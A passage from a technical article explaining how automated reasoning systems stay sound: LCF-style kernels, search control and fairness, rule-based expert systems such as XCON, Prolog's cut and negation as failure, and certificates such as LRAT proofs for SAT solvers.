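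A missed match normally makes a system incomplete but not unsound. It can make the system unsound, however, when a rule depends on the absence of a fact. Suppose an authorised person may open the file unless the register lists them as suspended. If the matcher misses the entry suspended(cy), the system will wrongly let Cy open the file. The recorded substitution, x = cy, still looks correct, so the checker has to search the register for the suspension.

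### From one sound step to a sound derivation

Once the premises match, the system still needs a justification for drawing the conclusion. An inference rule is sound if its conclusion is true under every interpretation of the symbols that makes its premises true. The one inference rule used in the delegation example is sound.

If R2 is true, it is true for all values of x and y, including ben and cy. If authorised(ben) and delegates(ben,cy) are also true, then authorised(cy) must be true. R2 is one of the premises, so a bad company policy does not make the inference rule unsound.

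Soundness extends from one step to a whole derivation by induction. Suppose the premises are true and every other line of the derivation follows from earlier lines by a sound rule. If the earlier lines are true, the rule guarantees that the new line is true as well. So, taking the lines in order, each one is true, including the conclusion, however long the derivation is.

A checker must require each premise to come from the knowledge base or an earlier line, because otherwise two steps could justify each other. Suppose Ana has withdrawn F2 and someone submits two steps. One concludes authorised(cy) from authorised(ben) and F3, and the other concludes authorised(ben) from authorised(cy) and F4. Both apply R2 correctly, but each relies on the other and nothing connects them to Ana. A checker that looks only at individual steps would accept them.

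Checking every step can also reveal missing premises that readers have overlooked for centuries. In *Proof-checking Euclid*, Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2018) formalised the first book of Euclid's *Elements*. In the first proposition, Euclid builds an equilateral triangle from the point where two circles meet, but no axiom or postulate in his system says that they meet, so Beeson and colleagues had to add one. The proposition is true, just as Cy is authorised in the example with the faulty matcher, but Euclid's written proof did not establish it.

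### Milner's kernel

A separate checker can examine a derivation after the run. Alternatively, a system can enforce sound steps by giving programs no other way to create a theorem. Robin Milner developed this second approach in the 1970s for Edinburgh LCF, a theorem prover for a logic of computable functions. Paulson and colleagues explain that his early experiments kept running out of memory because his program stored whole proofs.

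Milner's solution relied on the abstract types of ML, the programming language created for LCF. An abstract type hides how a kind of data is stored and allows access only through a fixed set of functions. For example, a program might be able to look up and add entries in a dictionary but not alter the underlying table directly. Milner made theorems an abstract type, and the only functions that could create a theorem were the inference rules of his logic. The part of the program that contains these functions is called the kernel.

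A kernel for the delegation example could look like this:

```
module Kernel
    abstract type Theorem      -- only this module can create one

    function fact(f)
        if f is not a fact in the knowledge base: fail
        return new Theorem(f)

    function apply(rule, s, premises)      -- s is the substitution
        if rule is not in the knowledge base: fail
        if rule has more or fewer conditions than premises: fail
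        for each condition c and its premise p:
            if substitute(s, c) differs from statement(p): fail
        return new Theorem(substitute(s, conclusion(rule)))

    function statement(t)      -- any program may read a theorem
        return the proposition in t
```

Code outside the kernel can use any method it likes to find the proof, but it has to call these functions to produce the result:

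```
a = apply(R1, {x = ana}, [fact(F1)])
b = apply(R2, {x = ana, y = ben}, [a, fact(F2)])
c = apply(R2, {x = ben, y = cy}, [b, fact(F3)])
```

Here c is the theorem authorised(cy). A faulty matcher that calls apply with a, F5, x = ana and y = cy gets an error, because delegates(ana,cy) differs from F5. The circular argument about Ben and Cy also fails, because the program would need each theorem to create the other and so has nothing to pass to apply. In effect, the kernel performs the induction as the program runs.

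If another part of the program tries to create a value of type Theorem directly, the language's compiler rejects it. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) says that in Isabelle, which has a large set of tools around a small kernel, a bug in those tools can make the kernel refuse a proof but cannot lead to a false theorem. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), which reports a computer-checked proof about the densest way to pack spheres, says that this design reduces the risk of unsoundness to the risk of an error in the kernel, provided the programmers have implemented the architecture correctly.

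### Discarding the proof or keeping it

A theorem in Milner's design contains its statement but not its proof. The way the program created the theorem guarantees that a proof existed. Paulson and colleagues consider saving this memory as important today as in the 1970s, because proofs have grown along with computer memory.

An outsider who receives only the statement authorised(cy) cannot tell which delegations it depends on. In the logic used by HOL Light, a descendant of LCF, each theorem includes a set of assumptions. If a program entered the facts as assumptions, the theorem could show that Cy's access depends on F1, F2 and F3, but not which steps led to that conclusion. To check the steps, the auditor would have to rerun the proof script, which is the code that directs the search for a proof. The formal proof itself is called a proof object.

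Some systems keep proof objects, which Paulson and colleagues say are an intrinsic part of proof assistants based on constructive type theory, such as Coq. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) describes the workflow in which a proof assistant produces a proof object for a small kernel to verify, a requirement known as the de Bruijn criterion. Keeping the proof takes more space, but someone can then check it later with a different program.

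In the Euclid project, Beeson and colleagues wrote 235 proofs in a simple part of first-order logic and debugged them with a tool they had made themselves. They then checked the proofs in both HOL Light and Coq, two systems with different logical foundations, so a reader does not need to trust the homemade tool. Checking the proofs this way would have been much harder if the tool had reported only that each theorem was correct.

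### How small a kernel can be

HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels. In *Developments in Formal Proofs*, Hales (2014) puts it at about 400 lines of code, including the inference rules, the axioms and the definitions of types and terms. The kernel has ten rules of logic, three mathematical axioms, and rules for introducing new constants and types. Paulson and colleagues put the whole HOL Light distribution in 2019 at 84 megabytes, although much of such a distribution is proof libraries.

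Hales outlines a proof that the logic is consistent, using the same induction as above. He interprets its types as sets, then checks that the three axioms are true under this interpretation and that each of the ten rules preserves truth. Every theorem must therefore be true under the interpretation. The proposition FALSE is not, so it cannot be a theorem. The argument assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

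It also concerns the logic on paper, so the code could still contain mistakes. John Harrison, who developed HOL Light, used the system to verify its own kernel. Gödel's work implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof needed an additional axiom. Harrison translated the kernel's code back into HOL so that the proof covered the code as well as the logic. Other researchers later translated the proof automatically into two related systems and checked it there, which makes it less likely that the proof succeeded only because of a fault in HOL Light.

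Hales also reports gaps in this verification. HOL Light runs in OCaml, a dialect of ML. OCaml has a feature that can bypass its type system, and at the time it also let programs change text after creating it, so someone could edit a theorem to state something that nobody had proved. A team working on CakeML, another dialect of ML with a precise mathematical definition, closed these gaps and extended the proof to new definitions and types. Hales specifies that the team verified an implementation of the kernel in CakeML, whereas *FASiM* (2020) says only that the CakeML project verified HOL Light's kernel. The version that most people run still depends on OCaml.

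### Derived rules and tactics

A kernel with ten rules can make even simple proofs very long, so HOL Light builds larger operations from smaller ones. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes the system as a tower of functions with the kernel at the bottom. Users can add new functions at the top, but every theorem still comes from the kernel.

A function of this kind that produces theorems is called a derived rule. In the delegation example, it could take a list of people and prove that the last one is authorised:

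```
function along(people)
    p = first of people
    t = apply(R1, {x = p}, [fact(owner(p))])
    for each later person q in people:
        t = apply(R2, {x = p, y = q}, [t, fact(delegates(p,q))])
        p = q
    return t
```

The call along([ana, ben, cy]) replaces the three separate steps. If a bug makes the function skip Ben, it requests delegates(ana,cy), which the kernel rejects because that fact is not in the knowledge base. The auditor does not need to approve the new function.

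LCF also introduced tactics, which work backward from a goal. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals that should suffice to prove it, along with a function called a validation. The validation turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For authorised(cy), a tactic could use F3 and return the subgoal authorised(ben). Its validation would call apply with R2, the theorem authorised(ben), and F3. Once the user or another tactic has proved all the subgoals, the system runs the validations to build the proof forward. Users can combine tactics to run them in sequence, try alternatives, or repeat one until it fails.

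Tactics are outside the kernel too. A faulty tactic could return no subgoals for authorised(cy), making the goal appear solved. The error would show up when the tactic's validation called the kernel and could not produce the theorem. Paulson and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees in advance that a validation will produce the expected theorem. The kernel's check protects soundness, but a user may do a lot of work before discovering the problem.

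The design that provides this protection also makes proof procedures harder to write, as Paulson and colleagues acknowledge. *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that programmers have to implement each basic inference rule twice, once as a function that produces theorems and once as a tactic. Derived rules and tactics shorten what the user writes, but the computer still has to perform every basic step in the kernel. A method that finds an answer quickly may therefore take much longer to prove it.

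Isabelle avoids the double programming by storing inference rules as templates. Unification can match a template's premises with known theorems to work forward, or its conclusion with a goal to work backward. The drawback is that higher-order unification becomes part of the lowest level of the system, so an auditor of that level has to consider the unification code as well. The delegation kernel above doesn't have this problem, because apply only has to substitute and compare, however complicated the matcher is.

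## Choosing what to explore

Another part of the program chooses each step before the kernel accepts or rejects it. On hard problems, most of the work goes into this choice, because a theorem prover may have millions of possible inferences and need only a few dozen.

In *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, Kowalski (1979) argued that every algorithm has a logic component and a control component. The logic is the knowledge the program uses to solve the problem, and the control is how it uses that knowledge, including the order in which it tries things. On his account, the logic determines what the algorithm means and the control affects only its efficiency, so a programmer can make a program faster by changing the control without rechecking whether its answers are correct. Kowalski wanted programmers to keep the two visibly separate in the program text.

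### One set of rules, several algorithms

Suppose the delegation system works backward and depth-first, following one line of reasoning to its end before returning to the alternatives. It keeps no record of the goals it has already encountered. To establish authorised(cy), it tries R1 and finds that Cy is not the owner. It then tries R2, which has two conditions, and solves the delegates condition first. The rest of the search depends on whether F2 or F4 comes first in the list of facts.

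| Current goal | F2 before F4 | F4 before F2 |
|---|---|---|
| authorised(cy) | F3 gives x = ben | F3 gives x = ben |
| authorised(ben) | F2 gives x = ana | F4 gives x = cy |
| Next goal | authorised(ana), which F1 and R1 establish | authorised(cy), where the search began |

The system finds the three-step derivation when F2 comes first, but loops forever when F4 comes first. The facts and rules, and everything that follows from them, are the same in both cases.

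Solving the authorised condition first gives another algorithm, which finds people who are authorised and then checks whom they delegate to. It succeeds for Cy if it tries R1 before R2. But if someone asks about Dan, it produces Ana, Ben, Cy, Ben, Cy and so on forever. The version that starts with the delegates condition finds that nobody delegates to Dan and answers "no" immediately.

Kowalski's word "efficiency" therefore has to cover whether the system finds an answer at all. More exactly, if every step applies a sound rule, the search strategy cannot affect whether an accepted conclusion follows from the premises. The induction in the previous section proves this, since it doesn't depend on why the system chose a particular line. The strategy does affect whether the system finds a derivation, which one it finds, and how long that takes.

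*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a paper about when an AI system may rely on a message, defines the consequences of a knowledge base without mentioning order. They are the smallest set that contains the facts and is closed under the rules, meaning that whenever a rule's premises are in the set, its conclusion is too. In the delegation example, the set's eight members are the five facts and the authorisations of Ana, Ben and Cy. Any search that applies the rules correctly stays inside the set, though it may not reach every member. Alglave and Cousot also point out that adding facts never removes a conclusion from such a set. Kowalski's thesis depends on this property, which some practical systems lack.

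### Fairness

A search strategy is fair if it never postpones an inference forever. More exactly, for every inference whose premises the system keeps, the system must eventually either carry out the inference or hold something that makes its conclusion unnecessary. The search that tried F4 first was unfair because it never tried F2.

Searches that work forward can be unfair too. Suppose again that everyone automatically delegates to their deputy. From authorised(ana), the system can conclude authorised(deputy(ana)), then authorised(deputy(deputy(ana))), and so on. If it always works on its newest conclusion, everything it concludes will follow from the premises, but it will never return to F2 and so will never conclude that Ben is authorised. If it worked on the oldest conclusion first, it would soon find that he is.

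A complete system needs both enough inference rules for a derivation to exist whenever the goal follows and a fair strategy to find that derivation. Fairness sets no limit on how long the search takes, and if the goal does not follow, the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every goal in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises.

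### Conflict resolution

Production systems, the if-then systems for which Forgy designed Rete, often find several rules whose conditions fit at the same time. Conflict resolution is the policy for choosing between these matches. OPS5, a production language from about 1980, offered two such policies, LEX and MEA. LEX works roughly as follows:

1. Discard any match that the system has already used.
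2. For each remaining match, list the time stamps of its facts from newest to oldest. Compare the lists position by position, as in a dictionary, and prefer the match with the newer fact at the first difference.
3. If matches are still tied, prefer the rule with more tests in its conditions.

The second step makes the system work on new facts first, as the University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* explains. The third favours rules for special cases over general ones. According to its manual, RuleWorks, another rule language, measures specificity similarly, by counting the tests in a rule's conditions.

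If rules only add propositions, these preferences affect the route the search takes and, as the deputies show, its fairness. But production rules can also delete and change facts. Suppose the software that opens the file has one free licence. A new rule, R3, gives a free licence to an authorised person and deletes the fact that it is free.

If a clerk enters the licence after F1 to F5, R1 first produces authorised(ana). The system can then use R2 with F2 to authorise Ben, or use R3 to give Ana the licence. Both matches involve the new fact authorised(ana), so the system compares their next newest facts. The licence is newer than F2, so Ana gets it. If the clerk enters the licence before the other facts, F2 is newer and the system applies R2 first. By the same preference, it then derives authorised(cy) before it gives anyone the licence. Cy's authorisation is now the newest, so Cy gets the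 licence.

An auditor who replays either run will find that every step applied its rule correctly. The rules do not determine who should get the licence, so the outcome depended on the conflict resolution policy, which used the order in which a clerk entered the facts. An auditor of such a system therefore has to read the policy as well as the rules.

### The given-clause loop

E and Vampire, two leading theorem provers for first-order logic, never delete a fact in this way. They add the negation of the goal to the premises and look for a contradiction. They work with clauses, which are alternatives joined by "or", so R2 becomes "x is not authorised, or x does not delegate to y, or y is authorised". A contradiction appears as the empty clause, which has no alternatives left.

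The prover keeps its clauses in two sets. Active clauses are those whose inferences with each other it has already made, and passive clauses are waiting. At the start, every clause is passive. The prover then repeats this loop:

1. Choose a passive clause, known as the given clause.
2. If it is the empty clause, stop and report a proof.
3. Simplify it with the active clauses, and discard it if they make it redundant. Otherwise, delete any active clauses that it makes redundant.
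4. Make it active, and carry out every possible inference between it and the active clauses.
5. Add the conclusions to the passive set.

Almost all of the search strategy lies in step 1. A common measure is a clause's weight, in the simplest case its number of symbols. Authorised(ben) has a weight of 2 and authorised(deputy(deputy(ana))) has a weight of 4, so a prover that picks light clauses first will reach Ben before it has processed many of the deputy clauses. Light clauses also tend to be closer to the empty clause. A prover can also choose by age, favouring the clauses that have waited longest.

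Provers usually combine the two measures, for instance by choosing five clauses by weight and then one by age. Choosing by age guarantees fairness, however badly the other measure performs. If ten older clauses are ahead of a given one, the prover will reach it within 66 choices, because every sixth choice removes the oldest clause and newer clauses go to the back of the age queue.

Deletion in step 3 keeps the sets manageable. If the prover holds authorised(ben), it can delete the weaker clause "Ben is authorised or Ben is suspended". Deleting clauses cannot make a false conclusion acceptable, because it only removes premises, but it can cause the prover to miss a proof. For example, if the prover holds two copies of a clause and deletes each because the other makes it redundant, it loses both, although neither deletion looked wrong by itself. Designers therefore need an exact definition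 of when the prover may delete a clause.

### Separate proofs for the calculus and the loop

*A Comprehensive Framework for Saturation Theorem Proving* (2020), by Waldmann, Tourret, Robillard and Blanchette, gives such a definition and distinguishes two kinds of completeness. A set of clauses is saturated if every inference from it is redundant, so the prover has nothing useful left to add. A calculus, which is a set of inference rules together with a criterion for redundancy, is *statically* complete if every saturated set whose clauses cannot all be true together contains the empty clause. This property applies to finished sets of clauses, regardless of how the prover reached them.

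*Dynamic* completeness requires that any fair run from contradictory initial clauses produce the empty clause after finitely many steps. Waldmann and colleagues prove, for several versions of the given-clause loop, that a prover is dynamically complete if its calculus is statically complete. A run of the basic loop is fair if the active set starts empty and no clause stays in the passive set forever.

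The designer of a new calculus can therefore prove static completeness once and obtain completeness for the prover loops without a new argument about queues. Changing the clause selection only requires showing that every passive clause eventually is selected or becomes redundant.

The framework also accounts for subsumption, the deletion of a clause that a more general clause covers. Under the standard definition of redundancy, a clause did not make its own instances redundant, so authorised(x) did not justify deleting authorised(ben), although real provers routinely make such deletions. Waldmann and colleagues extended the definition to include these deletions and checked their framework in Isabelle. *Verified Given Clause Procedures* (2023), by Blanchette, Qiu and Tourret, later verified four versions of the loop in the same system.

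These theorems describe abstract provers, so they do not rule out programming errors in E or Vampire. Real provers also deliberately give up completeness. Vampire, for example, has a strategy that estimates which passive clauses it will not reach before time runs out and discards them. This often helps it find proofs sooner, but if the passive set then becomes empty, the prover cannot conclude that the goal does not follow.

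### Learned guidance

Step 1 affects only which clause the prover picks next, so designers can hand it to a neural network trained on earlier proofs. The network scores each passive clause, and the prover picks the one with the best score. Because the inference rules stay the same, bad scores can slow the prover or keep it from finding a proof, but they don't affect its soundness.

Using a network to choose what to explore does not change the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted result to be trustworthy. A bug in the network's code could in principle corrupt the memory of the program it runs in, but a certificate that a separate program checks would protect against that too. An auditor with such a certificate does not need to know how the network works, what data its developers trained it on, or whether anyone has tampered with it.

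In *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) added such a network to Vampire and trained it on the prover's own successful attempts. On unseen problems from TPTP, a standard collection for testing provers, the guided version solved 20% more than the baseline strategy from which it first learned. The comparison used a short limit on computation and only one baseline strategy. Vampire normally runs a schedule of strategies, so the gain over the full schedule may well be smaller. The same design can also use language models that propose entire proofs, as long as something else checks them.

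### XCON and the cost of hidden control

In many expert systems, engineers wrote the control logic into the rules themselves. The standard example is XCON, an OPS5 program that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The University of Auckland gives an English version of one XCON rule, about whether a disc fits into a cabinet. Its first condition is that the current step in the configuration process involves mounting options in containers. This condition only restricts when the rule can apply and doesn't describe the disc or the cabinet.

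UT Austin's *OPS-5 Rules* gives a made-up rule in the same style, which assigns a power supply to a cabinet that needs more than 5 amps and has more than 7 units of space. Two of its three conditions and two of its four actions concern the power supply and the space it takes. The other condition requires that assigning a power supply be the current goal, and the other two actions delete that goal and set the next one, dealing with the power cord. To find out why the system deals with the cord after the power supply, an engineer has to collect the goal conditions and actions from every rule that sets or deletes a goal.

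OPS5 encouraged this style through its MEA policy, which ranks rules first by how recent the fact matching their first condition is. Programmers therefore put the current goal in that condition to steer the system. LispWorks, which sells a competing rule system, points out that OPS5 allows only one conflict resolution strategy for all rules, and considers its own way of passing control between groups of rules much clearer.

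*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. DEC therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. RIME stands for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit"; R1 was the research version of XCON.

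These figures show that XCON needed a great deal of maintenance, but not how much of the difficulty came from hidden control. DEC kept releasing new products, and any configuration program would have had to keep up with them. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of XCON's *product knowledge* changed each year. If that is right, most of the rule changes may reflect changes in the products.

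There is also no measured improvement. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while DEC was still writing it, so they had no maintenance record for it to compare with the old version's. Even a clear improvement would have had more than one possible cause. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator That Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, say that the R1 project also devised ways of dividing the rules into modules, partly because the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain.

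Several engineering sources agree about the cause. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe XCON's maintenance as a "nightmare" and say that a major difficulty with large rule bases is that nobody has properly specified each rule's function. They relied on Soloway and colleagues for this and were promoting a system of their own. *A State Transition Model for Building Rule-Based Systems* (1989), from Bell Labs, similarly argues that rules express small, independent inferences well but not the overall structure of a solution, so knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the strategy become hard to tell apart. Interlisp's hosted documentation for the rule language LOOPS recommends keeping the two separate to make rules easier to read.

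CLASP, a system built by Yen and colleagues, is an example of explicit control. When engineers write an operation such as "display the car's status", they also declare how the system should choose between the methods for it. By default, CLASP applies any stated preferences, then keeps the most specific methods, then takes the one defined last. If a car has low tyre pressure and low brake fluid, and each has its own warning method, this default would display only one of the warnings. The engineer can instead declare that the operation uses all the remaining methods. An auditor can find that decision in a single line, whereas in OPS5 the outcome would depend on how the engine's general policy treated the two rules. Yen and colleagues argue for the benefits with a simple example and did not measure them on a system of XCON's size.

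### Where control changes the conclusion

R3, the rule for granting the licence, breaks the separation of logic and control by deleting a fact. Prolog, the language most closely associated with Kowalski's ideas, breaks it in other ways.

One is the cut, an instruction that tells the program to keep the choices it has made so far and ignore the alternatives. Suppose a programmer wants owners to have full access and everybody else who is authorised to have read-only access:

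```
access(X, full) :- owner(X), !.
access(X, read) :- authorised(X).
```

The symbol :- means "if", and the exclamation mark is the cut. Asked what access Ana has, the program finds that she is the owner, answers "full", and never tries the second rule. Asked whether Ana has read-only access, it finds that the first rule doesn't match, tries the second, and answers "yes". The answers conflict with the policy because the second rule, read as a sentence, gives read-only access to everyone who is authorised, including owners. The programmer relied on the cut to exclude them. Swapping the two rules changes the first answer to the general question from "full" to "read".

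An auditor who reads these rules as declarative sentences will therefore misjudge the program. The fix is to add the missing condition, that the person is not an owner, to the second rule.

That condition introduces a further problem, since the facts include who the owner is but not who isn't. Prolog handles this through negation as failure, which treats a proposition as false if an attempt to prove it fails. In 1978, Keith Clark justified this by reading the rules for a proposition as "if and only if". On that reading, Ben is authorised only if he is the owner or has a delegation from an authorised person, so a search that tries every possibility and fails shows that he isn't authorised.

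Negation as failure makes conclusions depend on the search. Suppose a security rule raises an alarm when someone who is not authorised opens a file. To save time, the engineers limit the backward search to two rule applications. Proving Cy's authorisation takes three, so the search stops before proving it, the system treats authorised(cy) as false, and the alarm goes off when Cy opens the file. With a limit of three, it would not have gone off. A control setting has therefore produced a false conclusion from true premises, which the exact statement of Kowalski's thesis was supposed to rule out. A failed search is a sound reason to treat a proposition as false only if the search covered everything.

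Alglave and Cousot avoid this by treating the negation of a claim as a separate claim that needs its own justification. A knowledge base may then justify a claim, its negation, both or neither. For Dan, the five facts and two rules justify neither authorised(dan) nor its negation. A company that wants to refuse access in such cases can adopt an explicit rule for doing so, and an auditor can then see that the refusal rests on a default.

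### What "no answer" means

When a system reports that it found no derivation, it is describing its search. Concluding that the goal does not follow also requires that the calculus be complete and that the prover has exhausted every relevant possibility. In the delegation example, a forward search can easily exhaust the possibilities. It derives three authorisations, finds nothing new, and stops, which establishes that Dan's authorisation does not follow.

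If Ana withdraws F2, Cy's authorisation no longer follows, but the backward search never returns the correct "no". Whatever order it takes the facts in, it keeps going from Cy to Ben and back to Cy. Clark's "if and only if" reading doesn't help either, since it allows Ben and Cy each to be authorised because of the other, whereas the smallest set of consequences leaves both of them out. A search that records its earlier goals can detect the loop, abandon it, and report failure.

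Many provers use a standard vocabulary with separate terms for a goal that does not follow, a search that ran out of time, and a search that gave up. An auditor needs to know which of these happened. If a system returns "no" in all three cases, the auditor can find out only from the run log.

When a search succeeds, the derivation it finds shows that its premises are enough for the conclusion, but not that they are necessary or why the system chose that derivation. Suppose Ana also delegates directly to Cy. There are now two valid derivations, one through Ben and one without him. If the system presents the one through Ben, a manager might think that removing Ben would end Cy's access, when Cy would still have access through Ana's direct delegation.

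When a search follows a simple strategy, an auditor can work out why it chose a particular route. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, generated proofs for more than 23 million logical statements with a depth-first search that tries alternatives in a fixed order, so the same statement always produces the same proof, including any backtracking. The system chose a route because the earlier alternatives in the list had failed. If a neural network chose the clauses, an auditor could rerun it and get the same scores, but the scores wouldn't give a reason for the choice that anyone could assess.

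This matters more when the choice of route decides the outcome, as it did for the employee who didn't get the licence. That employee has a better case for an explanation than a mathematician with a checked proof, who may not care why the prover found that one first. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, expressed its diagnostic strategy as explicit rules so that it could explain such choices. For the licence, it would be enough to add one condition, such as that the file's owner comes first. The derivation would then include the reason for giving the licence to Ana, and a manager could dispute it.

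## Verifying that the goal was reached

A derivation can be valid at every step and still not support the answer, because it proves something other than what the user asked or starts from a premise that nobody stated. Accepting an answer therefore requires three checks: the goal test, a step check that replays each inference, and a premise check that confirms the derivation starts only from statements in the knowledge base.

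Suppose someone asks whether Cy is authorised and receives one of these faulty derivations. Each fails exactly one check.

| Derivation offered for authorised(cy) | Goal test | Step check | Premise check |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and R1 give authorised(ana), which with F2 and R2 gives authorised(ben) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| F1 and R1 give authorised(ana), which with F3 and R2 gives authorised(cy) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
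| owner(dan) and R1 give authorised(dan), which with F5 and R2 gives authorised(cy) | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The flaw in the third derivation is the easiest to miss, since the conclusion is true and both rules are applied correctly. The delegation kernel from the section on inference would stop the second and third derivations but not the first, so the program that calls the kernel still has to compare the returned theorem with the goal.

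### Checkers that outsiders can write

The de Bruijn criterion requires a system to produce proofs that a small program can check. A sceptic can then write a new checker and run it on the proof. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who started the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (Nawaz, Malik and colleagues, 2019) compares more than 40 theorem provers on properties that include this criterion.

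Certifying algorithms extend the idea to programs outside logic. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns each output with a witness that the output is correct. A checker receives the input, the output and the witness. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues developed the general theory. According to *GraphTrials* (2024), they require that a witness guarantee the output is correct, that it be easy to check, and that there be a simple proof of why it guarantees this. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) reports that they even suggested every algorithm should be certifying.

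Suppose the company wants to form as many pairs of colleagues as possible, with nobody in more than one pair. Eve and Fay will each work only with Ana, while Ben, Cy and Dan will work only with one another. A program returns two pairs, Ana with Eve and Ben with Cy. These pairs are clearly allowed, but six people could in principle form three. As a witness that two is the maximum, the program labels Ana 1, labels Ben, Cy and Dan 2, and labels Eve and Fay 0.

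The checker confirms that every possible pair either includes someone labelled 1 or consists of two people who share a label of 2 or higher. If nᵢ people have the label i, there can be at most

n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

pairs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each person labelled 1 can be in only one pair, and a group of three contains at most one pair. Here the limit is 1 + 1 = 2, so the program's answer is the best possible. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* points out that this leaves two things to prove: that such labels always guarantee the maximum, and that the checker's code tests them correctly. Neither proof involves the much more complicated algorithm that found the pairs and the labels.

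### Why "unsatisfiable" and "optimal" need certificates

The claim that nothing better exists needed a witness, but the pairs themselves did not. SAT solvers have the same asymmetry. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make every clause true. If it finds some, it returns them as a model, which a checker can confirm by reading through the clauses once. If it answers "unsatisfiable", it returns nothing to inspect. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a checker cannot try them all.

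Claims of optimality combine the two cases. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) covers programs that search for the lowest-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal. One program validates the plan and calculates its cost. A separate certificate has to show that no plan has a lower cost, and the verifier also confirms that the certificate's constraints encode the original task, which is a premise check.

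Optimisers sometimes wrongly report that a solution is optimal. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that proof logging (writing a certificate during the search) exposed nine false claims from the commercial optimiser Gurobi, on four problems, and four wrong results from an exact version of another optimiser, SCIP.

Even the delegation system can certify a negative answer. To show that Dan's authorisation does not follow, it can return the set {Ana, Ben, Cy}. The checker confirms that the set contains the owner, that every delegation from a member goes to another member, and that Dan is not in it. The rules then cannot lead outside the set, so they cannot reach Dan. If the system had left out Cy by mistake, F3 would have led from Ben to someone outside the set, and the checker would have rejected the set.

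### A refutation in two steps

For SAT, the usual certificate is a clausal proof: a list of new clauses, each of which passes a simple check, ending with the empty clause, which marks a contradiction. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause excludes one of the four possible combinations of values, so no model exists. The proof shows this in two steps, each with hints that list the clauses for the checker to examine, in order.

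Step 5 adds the clause "x", with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true. This makes both halves of clause 2 false, which is a contradiction, so x must be true.

Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hints 5, 3, 4. There is nothing to assume this time. Clause 5 forces x to be true, and clause 3 then forces y to be true. That makes both halves of clause 4 false, so the four original clauses contradict each other.

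The checker looked at five clauses and never had to choose between them. A program for such steps can be very short. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or not x:

```
function check(clause, hints):
    mark every literal of the clause as false, and its opposite as true
    for each hint h:
        if h is neither an original clause nor an earlier step: return false
        left = the literals of clause h that are not marked false
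        if left is empty: return true            -- contradiction found
        if left has more than one literal: return false
        mark the literal in left as true, and its opposite as false
    return false                                 -- hints ran out
```

The first test inside the loop is the premise check. To accept a whole refutation, the program must also run the goal test, which confirms that some step with the empty clause passed this function.

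### DRAT and LRAT

Two file formats for clausal proofs differ mainly in whether they include hints. In both, numbers stand for variables, a minus sign for "not", and 0 marks the end of a list. With x as 1 and y as 2, the proof looks like this:

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add "x" | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| Add the empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

The first LRAT line gives the step's number (5), the clause (1), and the hints (1 and 2). A DRAT checker is given only the clause. After assuming that x is false, it has to search the formula for clauses that now have a single literal left, and repeat this until it reaches a contradiction. This takes little work with four clauses. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) explains that on real problems, checking one step can mean processing thousands of clauses reduced to a single literal. DRAT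 checkers use elaborate data structures to keep this practical, which adds code that an auditor has to trust.

DRAT leaves more of the work to the checker because its designers wanted solvers to be able to write proofs easily. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues added a step in between. A program called DRAT-trim checks the DRAT proof, works out the hints, and writes an LRAT proof, which a small checker then tests against the original formula. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because wrong hints would fail the small checker's test, and a valid LRAT proof is sufficient even if the DRAT proof it came from was invalid. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two LRAT checkers and proved them sound, one in Coq and the other in ACL2. More recent solvers can write the hints themselves. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) credits this line of work with making LRAT checking faster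 than solving when the solver is CaDiCaL.

Both formats also allow RAT steps, which can add a clause that does *not* follow from the formula. The new clause only has to preserve satisfiability, meaning that if the formula had a model before, it still has one afterwards. RAT steps are typically used to exploit symmetry. If a problem asks how to divide numbers into two interchangeable groups, the solver may put one number of its choice into the first group, because any solution with that number in the second group remains a solution when the groups are swapped. With RAT steps, the induction for sound derivations shows only that each step preserves satisfiability, but this is enough for the empty clause to prove that the original formula had no model. However, an auditor cannot treat a clause from the middle of such a proof as a consequence of the premises.

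### A proof of 200 terabytes

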